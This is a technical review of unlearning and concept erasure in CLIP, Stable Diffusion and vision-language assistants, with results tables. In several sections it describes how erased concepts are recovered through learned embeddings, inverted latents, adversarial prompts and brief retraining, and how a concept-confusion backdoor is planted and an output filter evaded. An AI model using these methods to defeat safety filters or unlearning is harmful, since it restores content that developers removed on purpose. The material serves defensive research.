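Cai, Tan and Asif (2025), in *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient*, tried to limit the damage by changing as little of the model as possible. Their method, SLUG, computes the gradient once, on the original model, and uses it to change a single layer. The forget loss $\mathcal L_f$ is 1 minus the cosine similarity of a picture and its caption, averaged over the forget set. The retain loss $\mathcal L_r$ is the contrastive loss on the retain set. They found that the contrastive loss did not work well for forgetting. One possible reason is that all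 the pairs in a forget set may concern the same person, so the model can raise that loss by mixing up the person's photographs and captions without losing the name.

SLUG gives each layer $l$, with weights $\theta_l$, two scores:

$$\text{importance}=\frac{\|\nabla_{\theta_l}\mathcal L_f\|}{\|\theta_l\|},\qquad \text{alignment}=\cos\big(\nabla_{\theta_l}\mathcal L_f,\;\nabla_{\theta_l}\mathcal L_r\big).$$

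A layer with high importance has a large forgetting gradient for the size of its weights. Alignment predicts the harm to everything else. SLUG changes the weights to $\theta_l+\lambda\nabla_{\theta_l}\mathcal L_f$, and for a small step size $\lambda$ this changes the retain loss by about

$$\lambda\,\|\nabla_{\theta_l}\mathcal L_f\|\,\|\nabla_{\theta_l}\mathcal L_r\|\times\text{alignment}.$$

If the alignment is zero, a small step hardly affects the retain set. (Cai and colleagues print the update with a minus sign, which would bring the pairs closer together. The plus sign fits their stated aim.)

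SLUG drops a layer if another layer has both higher importance and lower alignment. Suppose layer A has an importance of 0.9 and an alignment of 0.4, layer B has 0.6 and 0.05, and layer C has 0.5 and 0.2. SLUG drops C because B is better on both scores, and keeps A and B. It then tries ten step sizes for each remaining layer, taking a longer step if the model still recognises anything in the forget set and a shorter one if it doesn't. It keeps the layer and step size with the lowest accuracy on the forget set, and settles ties by accuracy on other classes.

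The main test removed five celebrities from CLIP, one at a time. The last two rows of the table show the results of SLUG's single step with other choices of layer.

| Method | Target person | ImageNet | Celebrities in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.05% | 60.12% | 61.38% |
| Gradient ascent, larger steps | 0.00% | 35.88% | 24.92% |
| Gradient ascent, smaller steps | 0.00% | 60.03% | 53.86% |
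| SLUG | 0.00% | 59.96% | 58.32% |
| SLUG's step on a random layer | 0.00% | 33.38% | 52.90% |
| SLUG's step on all layers | 0.00% | 59.70% | 53.74% |

Ten small steps of gradient ascent did not visibly reduce ImageNet accuracy, so the collapse in Yang and colleagues' test depends partly on how far the gradient ascent is taken. Changing only a well-chosen layer mainly protects close neighbours of the target, in this case other famous faces. Changing a random layer instead did far more damage than changing all the layers.

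In another test, Cai and colleagues removed seven ImageNet classes from CLIP's ViT-B/32, again one at a time: basketballs, beaches, castles, revolvers, rifles, school buses and sunglasses. Zero-shot accuracy on each fell to 0.0%. Accuracy on the other classes, originally 60.16%, fell by between 0.03 percentage points (after removing sunglasses) and 2.03 points (after removing castles).

The small losses are more informative than the zeros, because the search adjusts the step size until accuracy on the target reaches zero. Cai and colleagues also tested on only about ten pictures per class (10,000 for a thousand classes), and the original accuracy of 42.86% on rifles is consistent with 3 correct answers out of 7. After the removal of revolvers, accuracy on related classes was 43.59%, but without a figure from before the edit, it is unclear how much the edit reduced it.

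### Tuning only the text encoder

SLUG can select a layer from either encoder. In EVA01-g-14, the largest CLIP-type model that Cai and colleagues tested, changing one layer of the text encoder stopped the model from matching Elon Musk's name with his photographs, while still matching most other people's names with theirs. According to *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), Kravets and Namboodiri also unlearn concepts through the text encoder alone, using LoRA, which trains small additional matrices instead of the original weights.

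These methods can succeed on image classification without changing any image's embedding, because the text encoder supplies the classifier's weights. In the extreme case, a developer could replace the embedding of "basketball" with a random vector. The classifier would almost never choose that label, so accuracy on basketballs would fall to about zero, while accuracy on other classes would hardly change. As with projection, pictures of basketballs would keep their old embeddings.

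The success of text-only unlearning therefore shows that the edit affects only the comparison between pictures and text. Zero-shot accuracy alone isn't enough to tell whether a method has removed visual knowledge or only disconnected it from the class name.

### Forgetting one kind of turtle

Text-only edits can't make CLIP forget some pictures while keeping others that share their caption. Zhang and colleagues consider a developer who wants CLIP to forget box turtles but has only the label "turtle" for them. Removing that label would make CLIP forget all turtles, so the method has to change the image encoder.

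It works in three stages:

- **Forgetting.** For each layer, the method measures how sensitive the match between picture and label is to the weights, on box turtles and on other turtles, and divides the first by the second. It then trains only the layers with the highest ratios, using LoRA, to lower the similarity between box turtles and "turtle".
- **Reminding.** It trains the model on the other turtles. Because these are few and may differ from CLIP's original training data, it first adjusts their pixels so that the average activations match the averages stored in the model's normalisation layers.
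- **Restoring.** It takes a weighted average of the new weights and the original ones, choosing the proportions that give the best accuracy on a small set of labelled pictures.

*ICED* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem that pictures in the forget set usually contain other things besides the class to be forgotten. A photograph of an airplane may also show sky and a runway, and a method that pushes the whole image embedding away from its caption can damage those concepts too.

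ICED therefore splits each picture's embedding into concepts before changing the model. A chat assistant lists what appears in the forget set, and CLIP encodes each item on the list. The method subtracts the average image embedding from the picture and the average concept embedding from each concept, which brings the two clouds together. It then looks for a few concepts that add up to the picture. If $z$ is the centred picture embedding and the columns of $C$ are the centred concept embeddings, the weights $w$ minimise

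$$\|Cw-z\|^2+0.35\,\|w\|_1\qquad\text{with every } w_k\ge 0.$$

The last term penalises the sum of the weights, which sets most of them to zero. Suppose the remaining weights for the photograph are 0.5 for "airplane", 0.3 for "sky" and 0.2 for "runway". ICED deletes "airplane" and its synonyms and rebuilds the embedding from "sky" and "runway". One loss trains the image encoder to give the photograph this new embedding. A second separates the concept part of the embedding from the remainder, and a third is the contrastive loss on the retain set. The rebuilt embedding works much like Safe-CLIP's safe partner, but it comes from the photograph itself, so it can't be as badly mismatched as a cake and a child at a table.

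A theorem gives conditions under which deleting concepts is selective. Suppose each deleted concept has a similarity of at least $\alpha$ with a caption about the target and at most $\eta$ with some other caption. If the deleted weights add up to $m$, the target caption's score falls by at least $\alpha m$ and the other caption's score changes by at most $\eta m$. With $\alpha=0.8$, $\eta=0.1$ and $m=0.5$, these bounds are 0.40 and 0.05. The theorem covers caption scores for an embedding with the concepts deleted exactly, but not what the retrained encoder learns or what a linear probe could find in its output.

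Lin and colleagues compared the methods on CLIP's ResNet-50, with box turtles as the target. "Food" is a set of food photographs, and ObjectNet shows household objects in unusual positions.

| Method | Box turtles | Other turtles | Food | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 68.00% | 48.67% | 76.49% | 25.83% |
| Gradient ascent | 14.50% | 35.40% | 51.39% | 14.18% |
| Zhang and colleagues' three stages | 0.00% | 44.67% | 79.00% | 16.95% |
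| ICED | 1.20% | 50.68% | 71.66% | 20.91% |

Both newer methods are far more selective than gradient ascent. ICED better preserves recognition of the other turtles and household objects, though it loses almost five points on food. ICED's developers made this comparison and ran the competing methods themselves.

An experiment in forgetting CIFAR-10's airplane class supports the suspicion that training on a retain set can hide damage. With ICED's forgetting loss alone, accuracy fell from 66.61% to 40.53% on the other nine classes and from 53.81% to 41.80% on ImageNet. Adding the contrastive loss on the retain set raised accuracy on the nine classes to 70.92% but left ImageNet accuracy at 41.81%. Replacing the contrastive loss with the loss based on rebuilt embeddings raised ImageNet accuracy to 49.60%. Tests of unlearning should therefore include data not used in the training, because a high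 score on the retained classes is weak evidence that the rest of the model is undamaged.

### How quickly forgotten faces return

In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026), a different group from ICED's, tested whether forgotten knowledge returns after brief retraining. They used Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a chat assistant that has its own image encoder and answers questions in words. They did not test CLIP, but they included SLUG among the 13 unlearning methods they compared.

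The task was to name people in photographs. The forget set contained three public figures (Alex Ferguson, Chris Christie and George Osborne), and the retain set contained seven others, with 500 photographs of each person. After unlearning, Lin and colleagues retrained the assistant on part of the forget set, treating the original model's answers as correct. One per cent of the forget set's training photographs is about a dozen pictures, or four per person.

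The forgetting score is the percentage of test photographs of the three men for which the assistant did not give the right name. The unedited assistant scored 22.67. The table shows the score after retraining on different shares of the forget set. The last column shows how often the assistant could name the other seven people before any retraining.

| Method | No retraining | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% | Others named |
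|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLUG | 95.67 | 13.00 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 21.29% |
| HFRU | 99.67 | 84.33 | 92.00 | 3.33 | 1.33 | 99.14% |
| MMUnlearner | 100.00 | 99.67 | 100.00 | 54.67 | 15.67 | 86.86% |
| NPO | 99.67 | 99.67 | 99.67 | 99.67 | 99.67 | 4.71% |

After SLUG, retraining on a dozen pictures lowered the score by more than 80 points, to below the unedited assistant's 22.67, so none of SLUG's effect remained. The retraining also restored names that were not in its data. SLUG had cut the assistant's accuracy on the other seven people from 81.14% to 21.29%, and the 1% retraining raised it to 82.00%. The edit had apparently made the assistant worse at naming faces in general without removing most of its information about them.

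SLUG may be easy to reverse because it moves one layer in a single step along one gradient. Retraining on similar pictures follows a gradient that points in roughly the opposite direction near the original weights. Cai and colleagues found that CLIP's accuracy changed steadily as they lengthened the step, so going part of the way back should restore part of the class. They did not run relearning attacks on CLIP and list them as an open question.

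NPO (negative preference optimisation), which trains a model to make its original answers less likely, may resist retraining best only because it had already destroyed the assistant's ability to name anyone. Lin and colleagues judge MMUnlearner the most robust method. It estimates how much each weight matters for the target faces, for other faces and for knowledge in text, and changes only the weights that matter mainly for the target faces. The name stayed hidden after retraining on 10% of the forget set, and the assistant could still name most of the other people. Lin and colleagues place the serious decline at 50% of the forget set, but the score had already fallen to 54.67 at 25%.

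MMUnlearner looks much weaker when the question contains the name. When asked whether a photograph showed, for example, Alex Ferguson, the assistant still said yes for 41% of the forgotten men's pictures after unlearning, and for 75% after retraining on 1% of the forget set. HFRU, which retrains only the image encoder, did better at first, with yes answers for 4% of pictures, but this rose to 61% after the same retraining. So even the better methods had left much of the link between face and name in the model.

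The results for larger amounts of retraining are harder to interpret because hundreds of pictures could teach an assistant these faces from scratch, and the study doesn't compare the retrained models with an assistant that had never known them. The retrained models also became worse at naming other people. With HFRU, accuracy on the other seven fell to 47.00% after retraining on 25% of the forget set. Four pictures per person are much less likely to teach a new face, so the 1% results are the best evidence that the knowledge had survived.

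Lin and colleagues retrained on up to 1,000 unrelated images from PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of everyday things, but this did not bring the names back. Forgetting scores stayed the same or rose, while accuracy on the other seven people fell. Adding hints to the question worked better against some methods. When the question described Ferguson as a veteran football coach, and the other men in similar terms, SLUG's score fell from 95.67 to 67.33 without any retraining. The scores for HFRU and MMUnlearner did not fall.

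### Tying a concept to the wrong label

Unlearning breaks the link between a concept and its correct label. An attacker who can influence the training data can do the opposite and link an existing concept to a wrong label, using a concept-confusion backdoor, a type of attack that researchers described in 2025.

In a conventional backdoor, the attacker adds a marker, such as a small coloured patch, to some training pictures and gives them a false label. The trained model then assigns that label to any picture with the patch. In a concept-confusion backdoor, the trigger is something ordinary pictures already contain. The attacker might label pictures that show water as "dog", so that the trained model tends to give other pictures showing water the same label.

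Such an attack uses a concept the model already represents, so it doesn't need to teach the model a new pattern. It also doesn't need to alter any pixels, so a filter that looks for patches or adversarial noise would miss it. To detect the attack, a developer would have to notice that the labels are wrong or that the model's errors share a concept.

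## Erasing concepts from image generators that read CLIP text embeddings

When CLIP unlearns a class, it stops matching pictures of that class with its name. Developers of image generators usually have a stricter goal, which is that the generator never draws the concept, however the user asks for it. Many methods try to achieve this through text, because generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.4 use CLIP's text encoder to process prompts.

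### How a prompt reaches the picture

A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise in steps. Stable Diffusion starts from pure noise and works on a latent, a compressed version of the picture that another network turns into pixels at the end. At each step $t$, a network called the denoiser estimates the noise in the current latent $z_t$, and the model removes part of it. The denoiser also uses cross-attention layers to read $c$, the text encoder's output for the prompt, which has one vector for each token.

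To make the picture follow the prompt closely, the model runs the denoiser $\epsilon_\theta$ with the prompt and with an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)+\alpha\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big],$$

with $\alpha$ often set to 7.5. The words affect the picture only through $c$. If an edit turned the embedding of "a church on a hill" into exactly that of "a hill", the generator would draw the same hill, without a church, as it would for the shorter prompt and the same starting noise.

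The text encoder's attention layers spread the meaning of "church" over the vectors of the other tokens, and the generator reads all of them. Deleting the vector for "church" would therefore not erase the concept.

### Subtracting a concept from the prompt

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Surgery*, therefore edit the whole sequence of token vectors before the denoiser sees it:

$$e'=e-\rho\,(e_{\text{erase}}-e_{\text{neutral}}).$$

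Here $e$ is the embedding of the prompt, $e_{\text{erase}}$ that of the concept's name and $e_{\text{neutral}}$ that of an empty prompt. The number $\rho$ represents the concept's presence in the prompt, ideally 1 if the prompt contains it and 0 if it doesn't. Ideally, then, this method edits only prompts that contain the concept, while projection edits every prompt.

The system estimates $\rho$ from the cosine similarity $s$ between the prompt's embedding and the difference vector:

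$$\hat\rho=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(s-\beta)/0.02\big)}.$$

If the threshold $\beta$ were 0.30, a prompt with a similarity of 0.34 would get an estimate of 0.88, and one with 0.26 would get 0.12. The system leaves the prompt unchanged if the estimate is below 0.5.

To erase several concepts, Xiong and colleagues list the names of those they detect in the prompt, separated by commas, and encode the list as a single text. They subtract the resulting vector once, using the highest of the individual estimates as $\rho$. Subtracting a separate vector for each concept would remove their shared content more than once. For example, erasing gulls and sparrows separately would subtract "bird" twice and could damage every other bird in the picture.

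They compared the method with others that change the generator's weights. ESD trains the denoiser to steer away from the concept's name. UCE uses a formula to rewrite the cross-attention weights so that the name has the same effect as a different text. Receler adds small trainable modules and trains them against adversarial prompts. They erased each of CIFAR-10's ten classes in turn and used an object detector to check the generated pictures.

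| Method | Erased object drawn, simple prompts | Erased object drawn, paraphrases | Other objects drawn correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited generator | 99.1% | 87.2% | 87.3% |
| ESD (stronger variant) | 12.5% | 39.4% | 81.9% |
| UCE | 2.3% | 28.2% | 85.5% |
| Receler | 2.5% | 10.0% | 81.6% |
| Semantic Surgery | 1.5% | 2.0% | 85.6% |

The text edit doesn't deserve all the credit for the last row. A generator can draw a concept that its prompt no longer contains, because it has learned that certain things appear together, such as trees along a road. In this test, a detector therefore looked for the erased object in a first picture. If it found one, the system added the object to the list and generated the picture again from a more heavily edited prompt. (Xiong and colleagues used a different detector for the final scores.)

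Without this second pass, about four of 380 adversarial prompts succeeded against the text edit, compared with 15 against the best competing method.

The method also worked on styles. After Xiong and colleagues erased the styles of 100 artists, the average CLIP similarity between prompts naming those artists and the resulting images fell from 29.6 to 20.8 (on a scale of 100). For 100 other artists, it stayed at about 28.9. Quality scores on ordinary COCO captions were identical to the original generator's, as one would expect if the estimate of $\rho$ stayed below the cutoff for nearly all of those captions.

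### Carrying a concept from pictures to text

A single name may not cover a broad concept. "Violence" can mean bloodshed, a gunfight or a riot, and a method that subtracts one vector may miss some of these. *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from SLUG's, looks for a concept's varieties in images and then translates them into text.

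For a broad concept, the method starts with 400 prompts that include the concept and a matching version of each that leaves it out. The generator produces four images for each prompt, and CLIP's image encoder embeds them. Within each pair of prompts, the method subtracts the embedding of each image without the concept from the embedding of each image with it. This gives 16 differences per pair, or 6,400 in total. A clustering algorithm sorts these differences into 16 groups, and the average of each group becomes a prototype, a direction for one visual form of the concept.

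The denoiser can't take image embeddings as input, so each prototype must be converted into a prompt. The method starts with a short sequence of random token vectors and adjusts them over 2,000 steps to align the text encoder's summary vector for the sequence as closely as possible with the prototype. The resulting token vectors need not correspond to any words.

When a user enters a prompt, the system finds the most similar of these textual prototypes, $p$. If the similarity is high enough, it subtracts

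$$\beta\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,p)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

from the usual noise estimate at every step, where $\beta$ now sets the strength of the push. The user's prompt stays as it was, and the generator moves away from what the prototype would have made it draw.

On I2P, a set of user-written prompts also used to test Safe-CLIP, a classifier flagged 35.6% of the original generator's pictures as inappropriate and 5.2% after the edit, compared with 5.7% for the best competing method. For two broad concepts, increasing the number of prototypes from one to 16 strengthened the suppression but made the pictures match their prompts less well. Narrow concepts needed fewer prototypes. Cai and colleagues used two for cartoon characters and one for an artist's style. When they erased the styles of Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso together, pictures in those styles changed by 0.44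 on a measure of perceptual difference, and pictures in other styles by 0.18. One competing method changed the erased styles more (0.75) but changed the others almost as much (0.74).

These results are evidence that a direction found in image embeddings can carry over to text well enough to control a generator. The image direction may still differ from the direction of the concept's name, because the search can use any token vectors and so may reach directions that no ordinary phrase does.

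### Three ways to ask for an erased object

Most tests of erasure use written prompts. In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) also tested inputs that people use to personalise generators and edit photographs. They erased each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD, UCE and Receler, then used a detector to count how many of 150 pictures per class still contained the object.

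They gave the erased generators three kinds of input:

- **Text prompts.** These were short phrases naming the object, and adversarial versions of them from an existing attack called Ring-A-Bell.
- **Learned embeddings.** A technique called Textual Inversion takes a reference picture and searches for a new token vector that makes the generator reproduce it. The user then puts this vector in a prompt like an ordinary word.
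- **Inverted latents.** The denoising steps are deterministic in the version that Weng and colleagues used, so one can run them backwards from a picture to the noise that would produce it. The generator then starts from this noise instead of random noise.

An attacker with the erased generator's weights can run the search or the inversion on that generator. An attacker without them can use the original Stable Diffusion and hope that the result also works on the erased generator. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which the erased object appeared, which was 96.1% for the unedited generator with plain prompts.

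| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text prompt | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Adversarial text prompt | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Embedding learned on the erased model | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Embedding learned on the original model | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| The same, with noise added to the reference picture | 74.0 | 54.2 | 15.1 |
| Latent from the erased model, empty prompt | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |
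| Latent from the original model, empty prompt | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
| Latent from the original model, prompt naming the object | 39.5 | 34.7 | 28.0 |

Receler's adversarial training protected it against adversarial prompts and against embeddings learned elsewhere, but not against embeddings learned on the erased model or against latents. Some objects were much harder to erase than others. With plain prompts, Receler still generated cars 50.7% of the time, but birds only 2.7%. Weng and colleagues suggest this is because cars vary more in appearance.

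The rates for plain prompts are higher than in Xiong and colleagues' test, where Receler drew the erased object 2.5% of the time. The two groups used different prompts and detectors, so comparisons within each study are more reliable than comparisons between the studies.

### Why the object comes back

The denoiser's output depends on both the latent $z_t$ and the text vectors $c$. ESD, UCE and Receler mainly change this output when $c$ encodes the object's name or something close to it. The rest of what the generator learned about drawing the object may remain in its weights.

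Textual Inversion searches for a way to reach it. With the weights fixed, it looks for the token vector $v$ that minimises the error in predicting the noise on reference pictures,

$$v^*=\arg\min_v\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,[c,v])\big\|^2,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise that was really added and $[c,v]$ is a prompt that includes the new vector. This vector still passes through the text encoder and the edited cross-attention layers, but it can take values that no word in the vocabulary has. An edit that covers the name and its paraphrases leaves many such values untouched. The situation resembles the 60-degree angle between the text and image directions for "policeman", where deleting one direction left most of the other.

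An inverted latent bypasses the text conditioning because the starting noise already contains the object's shape and colours, and with an empty prompt the guidance term in the formula for $\tilde\epsilon$ is zero. UCE's results fit this explanation especially well. UCE changes only how the denoiser processes text, and with an empty prompt the erased model restored the object about 95% of the time, whether the latent came from the erased model or the original.

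Weng and colleagues conclude that these methods disrupt the alignment between text and images instead of fully erasing the concept. The learned embeddings are stronger evidence for this than the latents. A token vector in this generator has only 768 numbers, too few to describe a picture in detail, so most of the knowledge needed to draw an airplane must come from the model. A latent has 16,384 numbers, and running the denoising steps backwards and then forwards with the same network should roughly return the original picture even if the network had never learned about airplanes. A rate of 93% to 95% is therefore weak evidence that the concept survived. A generator trained without airplanes would have been a useful control.

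The latents still matter because photo-editing tools use them. If a developer erases a cartoon character from a model, a user who uploads a picture of that character may still get the character back in an edited scene. The user doesn't need the exact model either, since latents from Stable Diffusion 1.5 restored erased objects in versions of 1.4 between 78% and 90% of the time.

Weng and colleagues' remedy, IRECE, uses the cross-attention layers partway through generation to find the region of the latent that corresponds to the erased object's name, then replaces that region with fresh noise. With latents from the erased model and an empty prompt, this lowered the object's return rate to 35.1% for ESD, about 54% for UCE and 42.2% for Receler, still well above the rates for plain prompts.

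### A recovered embedding that works in related models

Shin, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, used recovered embeddings as a defence. They were responding to a problem with Safe Latent Diffusion, a safety method that relies on a written description of the unsafe content. Adding it to a generator that had already unlearned that content helped little and sometimes made things worse.

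They attribute this to the unlearned generator no longer responding to the description, which leaves little to steer away from. (This may also be why Safe Latent Diffusion worked less well with Safe-CLIP's text encoder.) They therefore used a search like Textual Inversion to recover an embedding of the concept from the unlearned generator, and used that embedding in place of the description.

The generators were four versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, fine-tuned with a method called DUO to remove nudity, with different limits on how far the weights could move. An embedding recovered from one version worked in the other three. In the version closest to the original model, DUO alone blocked 44.2% of adversarial prompts, and adding Safe Latent Diffusion with its written description raised this to 48.4%. Replacing the description with an embedding recovered from that version raised it to 93.7%,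 and using one from another version raised it to 90.5%. The stronger steering also made the images differ more from the original generator's output.

The original Stable Diffusion also generated the erased content when given the recovered embedding. Shin and colleagues infer that the unlearned models share a leftover part of the text embedding space with their common base. An attacker might then need to recover an embedding only once to use it against several erased models. The evidence is narrow, since all four versions came from the same unlearning method and the transfer test measured defence rather than attack. M-ErasureBench tests transfer across methods, but only from the original model to erased ones. Embeddings learned on the original model restored the object far more often in models erased with ESD than in those erased with Receler, so transfer depends a good deal on how the developer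 erased the concept.

### Training the text encoder against recovered embeddings

One defense is to search for such embeddings during training and erase them too. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) introduces S-GRACE, which does this by retraining CLIP's text encoder. Unlike LEAF, which guards against typing errors, S-GRACE aims to block one concept while preserving the others.

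The method alternates between two stages. The first searches for token vectors that make the current generator generate the concept, while an added term keeps them close in meaning to the concept's name. The second trains the text encoder to move these vectors' embeddings away from the concept's original embedding, while limiting how far they move from their previous positions. This stage also holds the embeddings of 16 related prompts in place. Four rounds of both stages take about four minutes.

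Yin and colleagues attacked the erased generators with UnlearnDiffAtk, which optimises a prompt against each one. AdvUnlearn is an earlier method that also trains the text encoder adversarially. The table gives the percentage of 50 prompts for which the attack succeeded.

| Erased concept | Original generator | ESD | AdvUnlearn | S-GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 100 | 36 | 2 | 0 |
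| Churches | 100 | 68 | 6 | 4 |
| Parachutes | 100 | 60 | 14 | 0 |

With 50 prompts, a difference of two points is one prompt. Both adversarially trained encoders are clearly harder to attack than ESD, and erasure did little harm to other pictures. The average CLIP similarity between ordinary captions and their pictures fell from 31.3 to 31.2 after S-GRACE erased Van Gogh and to 30.3 after it erased churches.

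A zero in such a table can be misleading, however, because a generator that can hardly draw anything will fail to draw the erased concept. When Yin and colleagues removed either of the terms that protect the encoder's other knowledge, the success rate of attacks on an erased concept also dropped to zero, but the similarity between generated images and ordinary captions fell to about 16.

S-GRACE remains vulnerable to an attack that learns a new token vector from images, much like Textual Inversion. S-GRACE's search takes 10 steps per round and stays near the concept's name, whereas the learned embeddings in M-ErasureBench took 1,500 steps, so an attacker can search much further from the name. Retraining the text encoder also leaves the denoiser unchanged, so it should offer little protection against an attack that starts from an inverted latent and uses an empty prompt.

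### Checking the finished picture

A filter on the output can catch a concept regardless of how the user asked for it. *Espresso* (Das, Duddu and colleagues, 2024) builds such a filter from CLIP. It embeds the finished picture and compares it with two texts, one for the unacceptable concept and one for an acceptable alternative, such as "R2D2" and "robot". If the picture is closer to the unacceptable text, the system shows a replacement image.

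Stable Diffusion's own filter is thought to check only whether a picture is too similar to a list of unacceptable concepts. An attacker can get past such a threshold by moving the picture's embedding in any direction that lowers the similarity. Espresso is a zero-shot classifier with two classes. If $x$ is the picture's embedding and $t_u$ and $t_a$ are the two text embeddings, all of length one, it blocks the picture when

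$$x\cdot(t_u-t_a)>0.$$

A picture with similarities of 0.22 to "R2D2" and 0.19 to "robot" would pass a threshold of 0.25, but Espresso would block it. To evade Espresso, an attacker has to make the picture look more like an ordinary robot than like R2D2.

Das and colleagues also fine-tune CLIP to push the two texts apart. On adversarial pictures, fine-tuning raised the unacceptable text's average lead in similarity from 5.79 to 8.35 for R2D2, but only from 5.46 to 5.48 for Captain Marvel. These similarities appear to be multiplied by 100.

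Espresso's performance depends heavily on the words used to name the unacceptable concept. It did poorly on ordinary prompts when the concept was "Nemo", which names both a cartoon fish and a fictional ship's captain. The final pictures scored 0.37 for how well they matched those prompts, where 1 is ideal. With "Nemo fish", the score was 0.97, though on a different set of prompts.

Das and colleagues found Espresso more effective than seven methods that modify the generator, but their test favoured it. They measured success by comparing each final picture with the same two texts in an ordinary copy of CLIP, and Espresso itself applies almost the same rule. An independent detector or human judges would have been fairer.

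The filter also inherits the weaknesses of CLIP's image encoder, including that it can be misled by written words and by small optimised changes to an image. Das and colleagues argue that a real attacker controls only the prompt and can't adjust the pixels directly. That is reasonable for a service that accepts only text. Someone using a tool that edits uploaded photographs has much more control over the final picture, and could try adding a misleading label or an adversarial pattern before uploading the photograph. The label would probably survive the editing better than the pattern, since the generator compresses the photograph and redraws its fine detail.

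## Unlearning in text and testing with images in vision-language assistants

Chat assistants that accept pictures usually take only the image half of a model like CLIP. The image encoder turns a photograph into vectors, a connecting module converts these into a form that a language model can process, and the language model writes the answer. If $V$ is the image encoder, $P$ the connecting module and $L$ the language model, the answer to a question $x_T$ about a picture $x_I$ is

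$$y=L\big(e(x_T),\,P(V(x_I))\big),$$

where $e(x_T)$ stands for the language model's own vectors for the words. CLIP's text encoder plays no part, so an edit to CLIP's text embeddings doesn't reach the assistant. Words and pictures now meet inside the language model.

This changes the argument for transfer. In CLIP, deleting a direction from a caption changes the score exactly as deleting it from the picture would, because the score is an inner product. An assistant's answer comes out of dozens of nonlinear layers, and no such identity holds. What words and pictures share is the language model's weights. Suppose a developer takes a small training step of size $\eta$ to lower a loss on written examples. The same loss on picture examples then changes by about

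$$-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{text}}\cdot\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{image}},$$

with both gradients taken over the weights being trained. If the gradients point in similar directions, the step also works on pictures. If they are perpendicular, it does nothing for them.

The product is the same in either order, so a small step on pictures should help with text as much as a small step on text helps with pictures. Unlearning takes hundreds of steps, so transfer could still be stronger in one direction. But a measured difference may also come from using different examples for text and pictures.

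### Two opposite findings from 2024

Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, argued that text-only unlearning could be enough, because every input has to pass through the language model. They trained only the language models of LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6, using only text, on a loss with three terms:

$$\mathcal L=-0.5\,\mathcal L_{\text{harm}}+\mathcal L_{\text{refuse}}+\mathcal L_{\text{keep}}.$$

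The first term is gradient ascent on harmful answers, the second trains the model to refuse the same requests, and the third keeps its answers to ordinary questions close to the original model's.

LlamaGuard, a language model, classified the answers as safe or unsafe. On an attack that pairs manipulated pictures with harmless-looking text, the share of unsafe answers from LLaVA-1.5 fell from 75.7% to 7.5%. On a broader set of attacks with pictures and text, it fell from 37.5% to 1.8%. LLaVA-1.6 improved by similar amounts, and accuracy on questions about ordinary photographs hardly changed in either model.

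Chakraborty and colleagues also concluded that unlearning with pictures brings no benefit and takes six times as long. Their evidence for the lack of benefit is weak, because the version with pictures learned from a small set of images of written requests, while the text version learned from a broad collection. They attribute the difference in results to coverage. When they instead fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 to refuse requests from a more varied picture set, unsafe answers on the two attacks fell to 7.9% and 6.8%, not far from the text-only results.

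Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, found that the safety training language models had received in text hardly applied to pictures. They collected 20,531 pictures of weapons, blood, pornography and similar subjects, generated a caption for each, and asked assistants to describe the harmful content of either the picture or the caption. LLaVA-1.6 avoided a harmful answer for 51.9% of the captions about guns but only 2.0% of the pictures. For Qwen-VL-Chat, the figures were 86.9% and 5.7%. The assistants handled captions about as safely as their language models had alone, so adding vision had not damaged the safety training.

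To find out where refusals start, Xu and colleagues read off the words each layer would predict if it were the last, and looked for the first layer at which an apologetic word such as "sorry" gained more probability than any other word. Around those layers, the hidden states (the vectors that one layer passes to the next) of a photograph and its caption were much less similar than the pair's embeddings in CLIP. Adding the caption's average hidden state to the picture's made the assistants refuse more often, especially when it was added at those layers. The refusal mechanism evidently still works on a picture when it gets a text-like signal. The result is weaker evidence that poor alignment caused the failure, because the added vector also carries the caption's harmful content.

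Xu and colleagues' remedy, TGA, trains the assistant to bring a picture's hidden states close to those of its caption at every layer. The rate of safe answers for gun photographs rose to 30.8%, still well below the rate for captions. TGA also beat Unlearn-FigS, a baseline they describe as textual unlearning. But Chakraborty and colleagues used that name for their version trained on pictures, so the comparison doesn't test the text-only claim.

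The two findings can both be right. The safety training in Xu and colleagues' test relies on the model recognising harm in the input, which fails if a picture's hidden states are unlike those seen in training. Gradient ascent directly lowers the probability of harmful answers, which may help whatever the input is. The tasks also differed, and training a model not to give dangerous instructions doesn't necessarily stop it from describing a photograph of a gun.

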